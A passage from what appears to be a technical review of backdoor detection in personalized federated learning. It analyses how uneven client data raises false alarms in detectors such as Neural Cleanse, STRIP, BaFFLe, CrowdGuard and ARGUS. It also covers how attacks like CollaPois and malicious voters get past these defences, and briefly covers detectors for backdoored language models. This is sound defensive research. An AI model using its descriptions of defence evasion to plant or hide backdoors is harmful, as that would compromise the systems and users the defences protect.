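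For 30 clients, these rules cut the average number of comparisons from 870 to 298. The experiment measured only this saving and included no backdoor, so it doesn't show whether separate limits improve detection. Because the method runs before averaging, it may keep a malicious model out of Client 3's average, but it doesn't show whether the client's finished model has a backdoor.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, argue that in federations without a server, a client's own data bias its view of its neighbours and weaken distance tests. Their method has each client search the models it receives for a trigger instead. Using this search alone kept attack success low but badly damaged accuracy as data became more uneven, because clients rejected too many honest models. A neighbour whose data come mostly from one class sends a model that leans towards that class, and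 a client testing it alone can mistake this for a backdoor.

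## How uneven client data changes the error rates

Uneven data can also make a client's own model look backdoored. Client 3's model tends to predict automobiles, which make up more than half of the photographs it adapts to. The same imbalance leaves the client with few images of other classes for testing.

### What a 20% hold-out contains

Fan and colleagues' published class counts include two other clients that are useful to compare with Client 3. Client 2, from a federation with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, has 459 frogs, 24 dogs, 12 deer, four airplanes and one truck, but no automobiles, birds, cats, horses or ships. Client 9, from the same split as Client 3, with a parameter of 0.5, has 130 dogs but only two airplanes and one automobile.

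If each client sets aside a random fifth of its 500 photographs for testing, the expected number in each class is:

| Client | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 91.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 26.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 3.4 |

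Client 3 has two frogs and a 64% chance of holding out neither. It could deliberately hold out one, but that would leave only one for training.

### Accuracy and errors per class

A model that answered "frog" to everything would score about 92% on Client 2's hold-out and pass most accuracy targets.

BaFFLe, which tracks errors class by class, avoids that problem but has too few images to work with. Client 2 has no images in five classes, so the share of mislabelled images from those classes is zero whatever the attacker has done. The test also counts images of other classes that the model wrongly labels "frog", but Client 2 holds out only about eight such images. If a backdoor made the model label an extra 3% of them "frog", the client would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one extra error.

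Tiny classes can also cause false alarms. Client 9 would hold out about five frog images, so a single changed prediction would move its error rate on frogs by about 20 percentage points. These effects follow from the counts, not from experiments.

### Trigger reconstruction

Neural Cleanse compares the size of the smallest working pattern for each label. This comparison is fair only if the searches are equally hard, which they are not for Client 2. Each pattern must make the model give the chosen label to more than 99% of the images. If the model already recognises all 459 frogs, a pattern for "frog" has to convert only 37 of the other 41 images, most of them dogs and deer, whereas a pattern for "truck" has to convert 495 images, nearly all of them frogs. The "frog" pattern could therefore easily be the smallest even in a clean model.

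Searching separately for each pair of source and target classes would make the comparison fairer, but Client 2 has source images for only 45 of the 90 pairs. In nine of those 45, the source class is truck, and the client has only one truck image.

The model's own bias is a separate problem that more images would not fix. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that searches, for each class, for the input on which that class beats the others by the largest margin, then flags a class whose margin is unusually large. The search covers all possible inputs, so it doesn't depend on which photographs the client has. But *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) says class imbalance can cause the same overconfidence without an attack. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the *MM-BD* detector flagged clean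 models trained on severely imbalanced data.

The results of the 2025 paper's own detector did not change as class imbalance grew, but the paper dismisses training sets as impractical if one class is more than twice the size of the others. Client 3 has 146 automobile images for every frog image. Its model should be less biased than that ratio suggests, because it also learns from other clients through the shared layers.

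False alarms can occur even when the data is balanced. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022), most false positives came from tests that used Neural Cleanse's search, possibly because some classes have natural features that fit inside a small mask. *Universal Soldier* (2023) predicts the same problem on traffic signs and larger datasets. Uneven data would raise a false positive rate that is already above zero, but no experiment has measured the size of that increase for personalized models.

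### Input screening

STRIP blends an incoming image with the client's clean ones and flags it if the model stays confident (low entropy). Client 2 would blend an ordinary frog mostly with other frogs. As an invented example, suppose that two blended frogs gave an entropy of 0.1, and a frog blended with another class gave 0.97. The average would be about 0.17, below the threshold of 0.28 in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gao and colleagues, so the client would flag its most common kind of input. Lowering the threshold to prevent these false alarms would let through more triggered images. Nobody seems to have measured STRIP's error rates on clients with different class mixes.

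The closest measurements come from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, who tested three detectors of poisoned training images on centrally trained models: activation clustering, ASSET and SCALE-UP. ASSET trains a model to respond differently to clean and poisoned images. SCALE-UP, which is similar to STRIP, multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the prediction stays the same. Lin and colleagues used handwritten digits, kept one class large and reduced the number of images in the other nine. The attacker added a patch to images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large class.

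| Largest class ÷ smallest | Activation clustering: detected / false positives | ASSET: detected / false positives | SCALE-UP: detected / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

As the imbalance ratio rose to 100, activation clustering missed more poisoned images, while SCALE-UP still caught them all but also flagged most of the clean ones. At 200, all three detectors flagged almost nothing. A model that favours one class probably keeps predicting that class when an image is altered, which would explain SCALE-UP's false alarms. The same bias could affect STRIP, though less severely if the client's model started from a shared one.

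### Comparison with a reference model

Client 3 has no frog images, so its locally trained model would mislabel real frogs. Comparing its personalized model with that local model would therefore raise false alarms on them. Client 2's local model was trained almost entirely on frogs and might label a triggered truck "frog" without any backdoor. It would then agree with the backdoored model, and the client would miss the attack. Both predictions are inferences from the class counts.

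Servers have a related problem when they compare clients' updates. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *BoBa* that outlier tests filter out honest clients whose data are unusual. They estimate the mix of classes in each client's data from its update, then judge the client against others with similar data. A client working alone can't do this because it has no such group to compare itself with.

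### Differences in risk between clients

Uneven data also make the attack itself work better on some clients than on others. For their Bad-PFL attack, Fan and colleagues report how success varied across clients:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBN | 84% | 90% | 96% | 82.2% |
| FedRep | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Under FedBN, the average is below the lower quartile, so a minority of clients must have had much lower rates. Given these quartiles, the top three quarters of clients average at least 90%, so the bottom quarter averages at most about 59%. Fan and colleagues suggest that private normalization layers lead some clients to learn features that overlap less with those the attacker exploits.

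*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) examines which clients are most exposed to backdoor poisoning. In its attack, CollaPois, the malicious clients pool their data and train one backdoored model $X$ in advance. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, that client sends an update pointing from the current global model towards $X$. When data are uneven, honest clients' updates point in different directions, while the malicious updates all point towards $X$.

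Lai and colleagues derive the share of malicious clients needed to move the global model towards $X$ in one round, in the worst case where honest clients push against them:

$$\frac{|C|}{|N|}\ge\frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of malicious clients and $|N|$ is the total number of clients. The angles between honest updates and the line of the attack, measured in radians, have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The attacker scales its updates by random factors between $a$ and $b$. With factors from 0.9 to 1 and no variance in the angles, the required share of malicious clients is 34% when the angle is 57 degrees and 14% when it is 74 degrees.

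The formula exaggerates the benefit of scattered updates because it uses an approximation of the cosine that is accurate only for small angles. With the exact cosine, the second figure is 22%. The formula still gets the direction of the effect right, and in the experiments far fewer malicious clients were enough.

On FEMNIST, Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by the sum of their clean accuracy and attack success rate, then compared each group's class mix with the attackers' pooled data:

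| Honest clients | Similarity to the attackers' data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Rest of the top 25% | 0.91 | 67.1% |
| Rest of the top 50% | 0.90 | 58.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 31.6% |

Attack success was part of the ranking, so it was expected to fall from group to group. The more informative result is that similarity to the attackers also fell. However, the similarity measure is crude because it is the cosine between cumulative class counts, which rise from the first class to the last for every client and so look alike even when the data differ. By this measure, Client 2, with its 459 frogs, has a similarity of 0.88 to a client with 50 images of every class. With ordinary class counts, the similarity is 0.34. The result is reasonable evidence that resembling the attackers raises a client's risk, but it doesn't show how steeply. Client 3 could not calculate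 its own risk this way, because it does not know who the attackers are or what data they have.

Whether uneven data help the attacker overall depends on the attack. Averaged over all clients, CollaPois succeeded 83.3% of the time with very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01) and 79.9% with nearly even data (a parameter of 100). Fan and colleagues found that the attacks they tested succeeded less often when data were more uneven, as Ye and colleagues did for BapFL. One likely reason for the difference is that CollaPois gives all the malicious clients the same target, whereas attackers who train on their own uneven data send updates that conflict with one another.

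### Defences measured on even and uneven data

Several recent experiments compare defences on even and uneven data, but these defences check other participants' models or updates, not a client's own finished model. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) ran 13 such defences in federations without a server and recorded the attack success rate on the worst-hit honest client in each run. Each federation had 20 clients, 15% of them malicious, and each client exchanged models with ten neighbours. The uneven splits used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

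Averaged over defences and two image datasets, uneven data raised that rate from 57% to 74% for IBA, from 33% to 52% for A3FL, which also optimises its trigger during training, and from 22% to 35% for Neurotoxin. Results on traffic signs show how much the damage depended on the defence:

| Defence | A3FL, even data | A3FL, uneven data | IBA, even data | IBA, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 4.9% | 85.1% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
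| MAD | 6.7% | 80.1% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| DFL-Dual | 5.1% | 79.8% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| BALANCE | 45.7% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| ABALANCE | 4.8% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 37.0% |

The first three defences rely on honest models being similar or forming a tight cluster, and uneven data prevent this. ABALANCE, Bouchiha and colleagues' variant of BALANCE, adjusts the permitted distance to the spread of the models a client receives, and it performed much better. But defences also failed when the data were evenly distributed, with IBA succeeding at least 67% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10.

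The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate test of A3FL on traffic signs, MAD kept attack success at 6% or less at every level of unevenness, compared with 80.1% in the table. Bouchiha and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may be because the attack was shorter. A neighbouring experiment on the same data lasted six rounds instead of thirty.

BackDFL measures attack success, so it doesn't show how many honest clients each defence rejects. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, report that directly for defences run by a server. Their own method looks for the layers on which clients' updates disagree most, groups clients by those layers, and then rechecks both the trusted and the suspected groups. The federation had 20 clients, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, across three attacks, the results were:

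| Defence | Average attack success, even data | Average attack success, uneven data | Honest clients flagged, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.5% | 25.9% | 32.5–42.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.3% | 60.7% | 40.3–42.2% |
| FLAME | 0.7% | 1.8% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.2–9.1% |

FedSurrogate's false positive rate stayed below 10% on all four datasets in the study, compared with 31–32% for FLAME, the defense closest to it in stopping attacks. Both detected nearly all the malicious clients. However, FedSurrogate's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4% against LF-Attack.

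FLAME's false positive rate may have little to do with uneven data. It hardly varied between datasets, and it is close to what a rule would produce if it always kept the smallest possible majority. With 20 clients, 16 of them honest, that majority is 11. If all 11 are honest, the rule rejects the other five honest clients, or 31.25% of the 16. False positive rates for even data would settle the question, but Abacha and colleagues don't report them.

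No published study appears to report both a detection rate and a false positive rate for a client that tests its own personalized model with only its own data. Fan and colleagues tested clients' models with balanced data, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much FLIP weakened backdoors, not how often clients detected them. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that found malicious clients with only ten clean images. The method repeatedly trains each client's model to do worse on those images and examines how the model responds. This suggests that detection may be possible with a small dataset, but the test runs on a server that can examine many clients' models.

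### Repeated tests and rare attacks

Without measured rates, a client can still work out how good a test would have to be. Suppose that Client 3 tests each of the 100 models it receives during training, that all of them are clean, and that the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{100}=0.994,$$

or 99.4%. Successive models share most of their parameters, so false alarms would tend to come in runs, and the chance of having none would be higher than this suggests. The expected number would still be five. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 100 independent tests, the client would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per test. Testing only the final model avoids most of this problem, at the cost of finding a backdoor later.

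Most alarms are also false when attacks are rare. If 5% of federations are under attack, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate would raise 135 alarms among 1,000 federations, and only 40 of them (about 30%) would be correct. A pass is more reliable, since only 1.2% of the federations that pass would be under attack.

Uneven data change this calculation from client to client. If the same threshold gave a 2% false positive rate for a client with balanced data and 30% for one like Client 2, about 68% of the first client's alarms would be correct but only 12% of the second's. A false positive rate averaged over all clients would be inaccurate for both.

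### Setting a threshold without a clean model

One way to set a threshold without a clean model is to compare the labels within the suspect model. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) does this with the smallest change that turns images of class $s$ into class $t$. It takes the reciprocal of each change's size, so an unusually easy conversion gives a large number. For each possible target $c$ among $K$ classes, it sets aside the $K-1$ numbers for that target and fits a probability distribution $G_c$ to the rest. If $r_c$ is the largest number set aside, its p-value is

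$$p_c=1-G_c(r_c)^{K-1}.$$

This p-value is the chance that the largest of $K-1$ draws from $G_c$ would be at least $r_c$. The client then corrects for testing all $K$ labels. In a clean model, the chance that the smallest of $K$ independent p-values is at most $p$ is $1-(1-p)^K$. With ten classes, the client must set the threshold for the smallest p-value at about 0.5% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

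The calculation assumes that all the numbers from a clean model come from the same distribution, which may not hold when the data is uneven. For Client 2, the numbers for the target "frog" would come from a handful of images (dogs, deer, airplanes and one truck), while most other targets would also have a number based on hundreds of frog images. The true error rate could then be far from the stated 5%.

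Input screening is easier to calibrate because the client needs clean images rather than clean models. Lin and colleagues use conformal prediction. For a score like STRIP's, where low values are suspicious, the client sorts the scores of $n$ clean images that it did not train on. Its threshold is the score in position $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is now the false positive rate it will accept. If future clean images come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging one is at most $\alpha$, whatever the shape of that distribution. With 100 images and a 1% rate, the threshold is the lowest score.

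That guarantee covers the client's inputs as a whole. Frogs are 0.4% of Client 3's photographs, so a test could flag every frog and still have an overall false positive rate below 1%. A separate threshold for each class would prevent this, but guaranteeing a 1% rate requires at least 99 clean images per class. With two frogs, the lowest rate the client could guarantee for that class is one in three.

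Public images might fill the gaps in a client's data. *DetectViT* (2026), which screens inputs to vision transformers, a type of image classifier, sets its thresholds with 64 or 128 images from unrelated datasets, such as photographs of food or flowers. It flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.14% if the scores follow a normal distribution. With 64 images, sampling error could easily move the true rate to 0.05% or 0.34%. The detector performed consistently well whichever dataset supplied the images. However, its scores measure disagreement inside the network, whereas STRIP's depend on the predicted classes, so STRIP's thresholds may not transfer as well from public images.

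A client that uses a threshold set on someone else's clean models risks more errors. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector for language models had no false positives on clean models trained the same way as those used to set its threshold. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Personalized models differ in their data as well as their training, so one client's threshold may not work for another.

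A client can estimate the detection rate by planting backdoors in copies of its model and counting how many the test detects. The estimate covers only the kinds of attack the client tries, and any backdoor already present would distort the results. Estimating the false positive rate would require many clean models personalized on data like the client's own.

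## Combining the checks of several clients

Client 3 has two photographs of frogs, but Client 9, in the same federation, has 25. Pooling test results could fill gaps that no client can fill alone. It could also make a weak test more reliable if the clients make different mistakes and most of them report honestly.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that ten clients test the same model. Each has a 60% chance of detecting a backdoor and a 10% chance of flagging a clean model, and the group rejects the model if at least $q$ of them raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance of rejection is

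$$\sum_{k=q}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k},$$

with $p=0.6$ for a backdoored model and $p=0.1$ for a clean one. Requiring four alarms gives a 94.5% detection rate and a 1.3% false positive rate. If one model in twenty has a backdoor, about 80% of the group's alarms are correct, compared with 24% for a single client.

Liars quickly undo this gain. Three malicious voters can protect a backdoored model by voting "clean", or block a clean one by voting "poisoned".

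| Alarms required | Detection, all honest | False positives, all honest | Detection, three vote "clean" | False positives, three vote "poisoned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 71.0% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.2% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 0.01% | 15.9% | 2.6% |

No threshold in the table copes with both kinds of lie. A larger panel helps only if liars are scarce enough. Let $m$ be the share of liars, $d$ the honest voters' detection rate and $f$ their false positive rate. A backdoored model must attract more alarms than a clean one even when the liars do their worst, so $(1-m)d$ must exceed $m+(1-m)f$. This gives

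$$m<\frac{d-f}{1+d-f},$$

or one third for the rates above. Three liars in ten is just under that limit, so the group would need many more voters to tell the two cases apart reliably.

The number of liars also varies from vote to vote. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten voters at random, at least three will be liars in 6% of votes. In 0.8% of votes, at least four will be liars, enough to reject a clean model even if every honest voter accepts it.

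Correlated errors make the combined check less accurate even when every client is honest. Suppose that in half of all cases the ten clients reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and in the other half they err independently. If four alarms are required, detection falls from 94.5% to 77% and false positives rise from 1.3% to 5.6%. If the clients always agree, the group does no better than one client. Different datasets help to make errors independent, but all the clients run the same test against the same attack. If Bad-PFL defeats trigger reconstruction on one client's model, it will probably defeat it on the other clients' models too.

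### Voting on each new global model

BaFFLe, the method of Andreina and colleagues, puts such a vote into every round of training:

1. The server averages the clients' updates into a new global model.
2. It picks ten clients at random and sends them this model along with a run of recently accepted ones.
3. Each client runs the per-class error test on the new model and votes to reject it if the test raises an alarm.
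4. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

The voters see only averaged models, so the method works with secure aggregation. It cannot identify the malicious client, and each rejection discards the honest clients' updates from that round. With three lying voters and the rates in the table, a threshold of four would reject about half of all clean rounds.

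Andreina and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. No validator held triggered data, and a single client attacked in one round after training had stabilized. When five alarms were required and only clients voted, the results depended on how many earlier models the clients looked back at. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

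| Earlier models | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | CIFAR-10, false positives | FEMNIST, attacks missed | FEMNIST, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

With 20 models, the clients caught every attack, and false positives stayed below 5% even when the server voted too. The server on its own wrongly flagged 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 updates, so voting removed most of the false positives.

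The perfect detection rate is uncertain because each setting included at most 15 attacks, and a method that misses 18% of attacks would still catch 15 in a row about one time in twenty. Andreina and colleagues also chose to use 20 models after seeing these results, and a federation that guessed 10 or 30 could do much worse. On FEMNIST, the attack made the model mislabel an entire class of characters, which is a much cruder change than a hidden trigger.

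The clients' false positives may be correlated. If ten clients voted independently, each with the 13.6% false positive rate of a server holding about one client's share of the data, five or more would raise a false positive together only 0.6% of the time. In fact, this happened 2.9% of the time. The gap could also be due to chance or to higher error rates among clients with uneven data.

Voting also helped against attackers who test their models on their own data and submit only those that pass. These attackers got past the server alone up to a third of the time. They got past the clients alone 11% of the time in one data split and never in the other two. None got past the clients and the server voting together. Attackers cannot see the voters' data, so they cannot be sure how their models will behave on it.

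The vote left little room for error, however. Against most of these attacks, at least five of the ten clients voted to reject, so as many as half could be wrong. Andreina and colleagues calculate that ten clients can then tolerate three liars, because the honest clients who are right would still outnumber the liars. But if half of the seven honest clients miss the attack, only three or four vote to reject, and rejection requires five votes. Lowering the threshold to four would let the three liars reject a clean model if one honest client mistakenly voted with them.

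The method also needs a stable and mostly clean history of earlier models, because clients use them as the standard for judging new ones. Andreina and colleagues let an attacker poison the model at rounds 100 and 300, before voting began. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor faded within about a round, so it did not spoil the later comparisons. A backdoor designed to persist, such as PFedBA's, might still be there when voting begins.

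Other teams got worse results. Zhang and colleagues, who compare models by the distances between their outputs, tested BaFFLe with a square patch on images and an added word in text. With 40% of the clients malicious, the attacks still succeeded more than 45% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points less than with plain averaging. They attribute this to BaFFLe relying on errors in ordinary predictions, which the image attacks barely changed. But Zhang and colleagues looked back over only ten models and started voting after ten rounds of training, long before Andreina and colleagues would have. Their results therefore show that the method is fragile, but not how well it works in the conditions it was designed for.

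### Examining other clients' models in secure hardware

A backdoor may leave a model's ordinary answers unchanged but still alter its hidden layers. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) has clients look for such changes in one another's models before the server averages them. This check also shows which client sent a bad model.

Individual models can leak training data, so the clients examine them inside secure hardware, a protected part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. The hardware can also prove to other parties which program it is running. Clients use such a proof to check the server's program, because a dishonest server could otherwise send fake models and learn about the clients' data from their votes.

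For each photograph $x$ and layer $l$, the program compares the layer's output $h_l$ in another client's model $w_j$ with its output in the current global model $w_t$. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for the validating client's own newly trained model $w_i$:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{dist}\big(h_l(x;w_j),h_l(x;w_t)\big)}{\mathrm{dist}\big(h_l(x;w_i),h_l(x;w_t)\big)}.$$

It then subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. The score is 4 if another model changed a layer's output three times as much as the client's own did, and 0.04 if it changed the output 1.2 times as much. The program averages these scores within each class and condenses them into one number per model. If the numbers above the median are distributed differently from those below it, or some are outliers, the program splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as poisoned and repeats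 the test on the rest.

Each client then votes on every model. Secure hardware keeps the models confidential but does not guarantee honest votes, since a malicious client can feed the program false photographs. With 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones, a majority needs all 11 honest votes, so one mistake by an honest client can let a malicious model through. Rieger and colleagues therefore group clients by their complete lists of votes, keep the larger group and adopt the most common list within it. They tested this with nine malicious clients that accepted every model and two honest clients that each missed a malicious one. Majority voting caught 78% of the malicious models, and the grouping method caught all of them.

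Grouping works only if each client judges models very accurately. A client that misjudges 10% of models would judge all 19 other models correctly only 14% of the time. Among 11 such clients, one or two would submit a fully correct list, and there might be no most common list to adopt.

The main experiment had 20 clients, each with 2,560 CIFAR-10 photographs, and nine of them were malicious. The attackers used cars in front of striped walls as the trigger and trained their models to stay close to the global one. The voters were accurate enough for CrowdGuard to find every malicious model and flag no honest ones. It did equally well with corner patches as triggers, with 49 malicious clients out of 100, and with class mixes ranging from even to completely separate. It failed only in the first round, when the model started from random parameters.

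In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against BaFFLe and never against CrowdGuard, though the test used a less settled model than BaFFLe is meant for. CrowdGuard's scores were perfect, but the clients had five times as many photographs as Client 3. The experiments also left out attacks such as PFedBA and Bad-PFL, which are designed to resemble ordinary learning in the hidden layers too. Checking 20 models took each client about 30 seconds, which is practical for hospitals with suitable servers but harder to arrange on a mix of phones.

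### Comparing reconstructed triggers between neighbours

In ARGUS, Biswas and colleagues' method for federations without a server, clients search their neighbours' models for triggers and compare the patterns they find. BALANCE instead relies on one client's judgement of how far a neighbour's model has moved.

When client $i$ finds a suspicious pattern $\hat\tau_j^i$ in the model from neighbour $j$, it asks $j$'s other neighbours what they found in the same model. It rejects the model only if at least $\kappa$ of them report a similar pattern:

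$$\big|\{\ell:\mathrm{sim}(\hat\tau_j^i,\hat\tau_j^\ell)\ge\xi\}\big|\ge\kappa .$$

ARGUS compares the patterns that different clients find because a real trigger should lead them to similar ones. A false alarm caused by uneven data depends on the data of the client doing the search, so the patterns should differ. To compare two patterns, ARGUS keeps only the strongest 5% of pixels in each and measures how similar their arrangements are.

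Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random smooth patterns and set the threshold $\xi$ to the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceeded, which was 0.42 for CIFAR-10. Clients therefore don't need clean models to set the threshold, but the calculation assumes that false alarms look like independent random patterns.

An experiment with 16 clients, two of them malicious, showed the benefit of comparing patterns. Each client had three neighbours, the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5, and one confirmation was enough to reject a model.

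| Similarity required | Models rejected | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each client decides alone) | 75.7% | 1.1% | 45.3% |
| 0.27 | 37.7% | 1.5% | 44.1% |
| 0.42 | 13.3% | 2.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.57 | 11.4% | 5.7% | 55.3% |
| 0.72 | 8.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% |
| No defence | 0% | 79.0% | 45.0% |

At 0.42, the detection rate was 82.8% and the false positive rate was 2.4%. Each client searched with at most one photograph per class, fewer than Client 3 has for any class. This suggests that clients can reconstruct triggers from very little data if others check their findings. With more uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25), clients rejected 82% of models when deciding alone and 14% when they compared patterns.

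The false positive rate was much higher on FEMNIST, between 27% and 40% depending on the trigger. Accuracy hardly dropped, possibly because FEMNIST is easier to learn from fewer neighbours. But a client that wanted to know whether a particular model had a backdoor would still get many false alarms.

The malicious clients in these experiments also lied, reporting one another's models as clean and sending random patterns when asked about honest clients. A random pattern is a weak lie because it is unlikely to match any other client's. A malicious client that saw the questioner's pattern before answering could copy it, so a safer protocol would make every client commit to its answer before seeing the others'.

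ARGUS also depends on having enough honest witnesses. When four of eight clients were malicious and a rejection required three confirmations, the detection rate fell to 16.4% and attack success reached 26%. In a ring, where each client has only two neighbours, two honest clients had no honest neighbour to confirm their suspicions. The attack succeeded 48.5% of the time on their models, compared with 5.7% on average for the other honest clients.

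ARGUS still detected 72.9% of the malicious models when the trigger was moved around during training, which also weakened the attack. Biswas and colleagues exclude triggers that occur naturally in a scene, because clients cannot compare these as patches. Noise computed separately for each image, as in Bad-PFL, would pose a similar problem.

### Voting when clients have different models

BaFFLe, CrowdGuard and ARGUS all assume that clients examine the same model. None of the three papers tests personalized models, so how well the methods would work on them can only be inferred.

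Under full sharing, clients could run BaFFLe unchanged on the global model before adapting it. A correct rejection would keep the backdoor out of the global model that every client adapts, but the vote would not show whether Client 3's adapted version has a backdoor.

Under FedRep, clients share only the feature extractor. To use BaFFLe, each voter would have to train a new head on every extractor in the series, and this extra training would add noise. CrowdGuard would be easier to adapt because clients could compare the outputs of the shared layers without any heads. Under FedBN, each client could insert its own normalization layers into the models it examines, but the hidden outputs would then also differ between voters for harmless reasons.

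ARGUS might reject too few malicious models when clients attach different heads to the same extractor. It treats disagreement between clients as a sign of a false alarm, but these clients might reconstruct different patterns from a real trigger, or find nothing if the backdoor is dormant in their own model.

A vote can also fail to protect the clients most at risk. Suppose a backdoor is active in three of ten personalized models and dormant in the other seven. The three exposed clients each have a 60% chance of raising an alarm, while the others each have a 10% chance. If the group requires four alarms, it will detect the backdoor about 18% of the time. Requiring only two would increase the detection rate to 81%, but also the false-positive rate to 26%.

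One client's alarm is stronger evidence about the other clients' models when their heads are similar. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, honest clients' models were on average as vulnerable as the attacker's, despite their private heads, so one client's alarm would be good evidence about the others. It would be weaker evidence among clients that sort photographs into ten classes and have very uneven data. A federation should therefore have its clients vote on whether the shared layers contain a backdoor, and leave each client to judge its own model.

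### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

A client could make better use of another's alarm if it received the evidence behind it. For example, a client that reconstructs a trigger could send that trigger to the others. Client 3 could then paste the pattern onto its held-out photographs and count how many its own model labels "frog". This takes a fraction of a second and needs no frog photographs. If the labels did not change, the client could check whether the altered photographs formed a cluster in the extractor's features, which would suggest a dormant backdoor.

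With this design, Client 3 does not have to trust the sender's verdict, because it tests the pattern itself. But a dishonest client could send a pattern that also fools clean models, such as a large picture of a frog, so Client 3 would have to limit the pattern's size and compare it with patterns for other labels. A dishonest client could also withhold a real trigger, and Client 3 could not discover this by checking the reports it receives.

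Clients could instead share numbers, such as the size of the smallest mask that makes their model predict each label. If the mask for "frog" were unusually small for most clients, and not just for those with many frog images, the group would have better evidence of a backdoor than any one client. Taking the median of the reports would limit the effect of a few extreme false values. Uneven data would still distort the comparison, so clients would need to leave out labels for which they had too few suitable images.

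More detailed evidence can reveal more about the data of the client that shares it. A single yes-or-no vote reveals little, although votes over many rounds together reveal more. Scores for each label could show which classes a client holds, and a reconstructed pattern could contain traces of its photographs. In a federation of hospitals, the classes alone might reveal which diseases each hospital treats.

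*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) studies language models that clients adapt by training small added modules. Each client reports only the positions of the $K$ parameters that changed most, not their values. Clients that plant the same backdoor should change many of the same parameters, so the server measures the overlap between two clients' lists $S_i$ and $S_j$ as $|S_i\cap S_j|/K$. It then groups clients with similar lists and excludes the suspicious group before averaging.

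The positions can still leak some information, and the basic method assumes that clients report them honestly. The method also works best when the attackers share a trigger, which is their strongest strategy. Without a defence, three attackers among ten clients reached nearly 99% attack success by the ninth round with one shared trigger, but only 33% on average by the tenth when each used a different one. Like voting, the method examines updates to the shared part of the model, not any client's finished model.

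Client 3 could send its model to other clients' secure hardware, as in CrowdGuard. Each client would run Neural Cleanse on the model with its own photographs and return only the mask sizes. This would test the model that Client 3 actually uses and make up for its shortage of frog photographs. However, it would require secure hardware on many devices and several minutes of computing on each. Malicious clients could still distort the results by supplying false photographs.

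## Whether any test can be guaranteed to work

Every test so far misses some attacks or flags some clean models. Better engineering might fix some of these failures, but others would affect any test. Which failures are unavoidable depends on how much attacked models differ from clean ones, how much computing the client can do and what counts as a backdoor.

### Overlap between clean and attacked models

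Suppose that Client 3 computes an anomaly index for its model, and that across many federations the index would fall into these ranges (the percentages are invented):

| Anomaly index | Clean models | Attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 to 4 | 20% | 25% |
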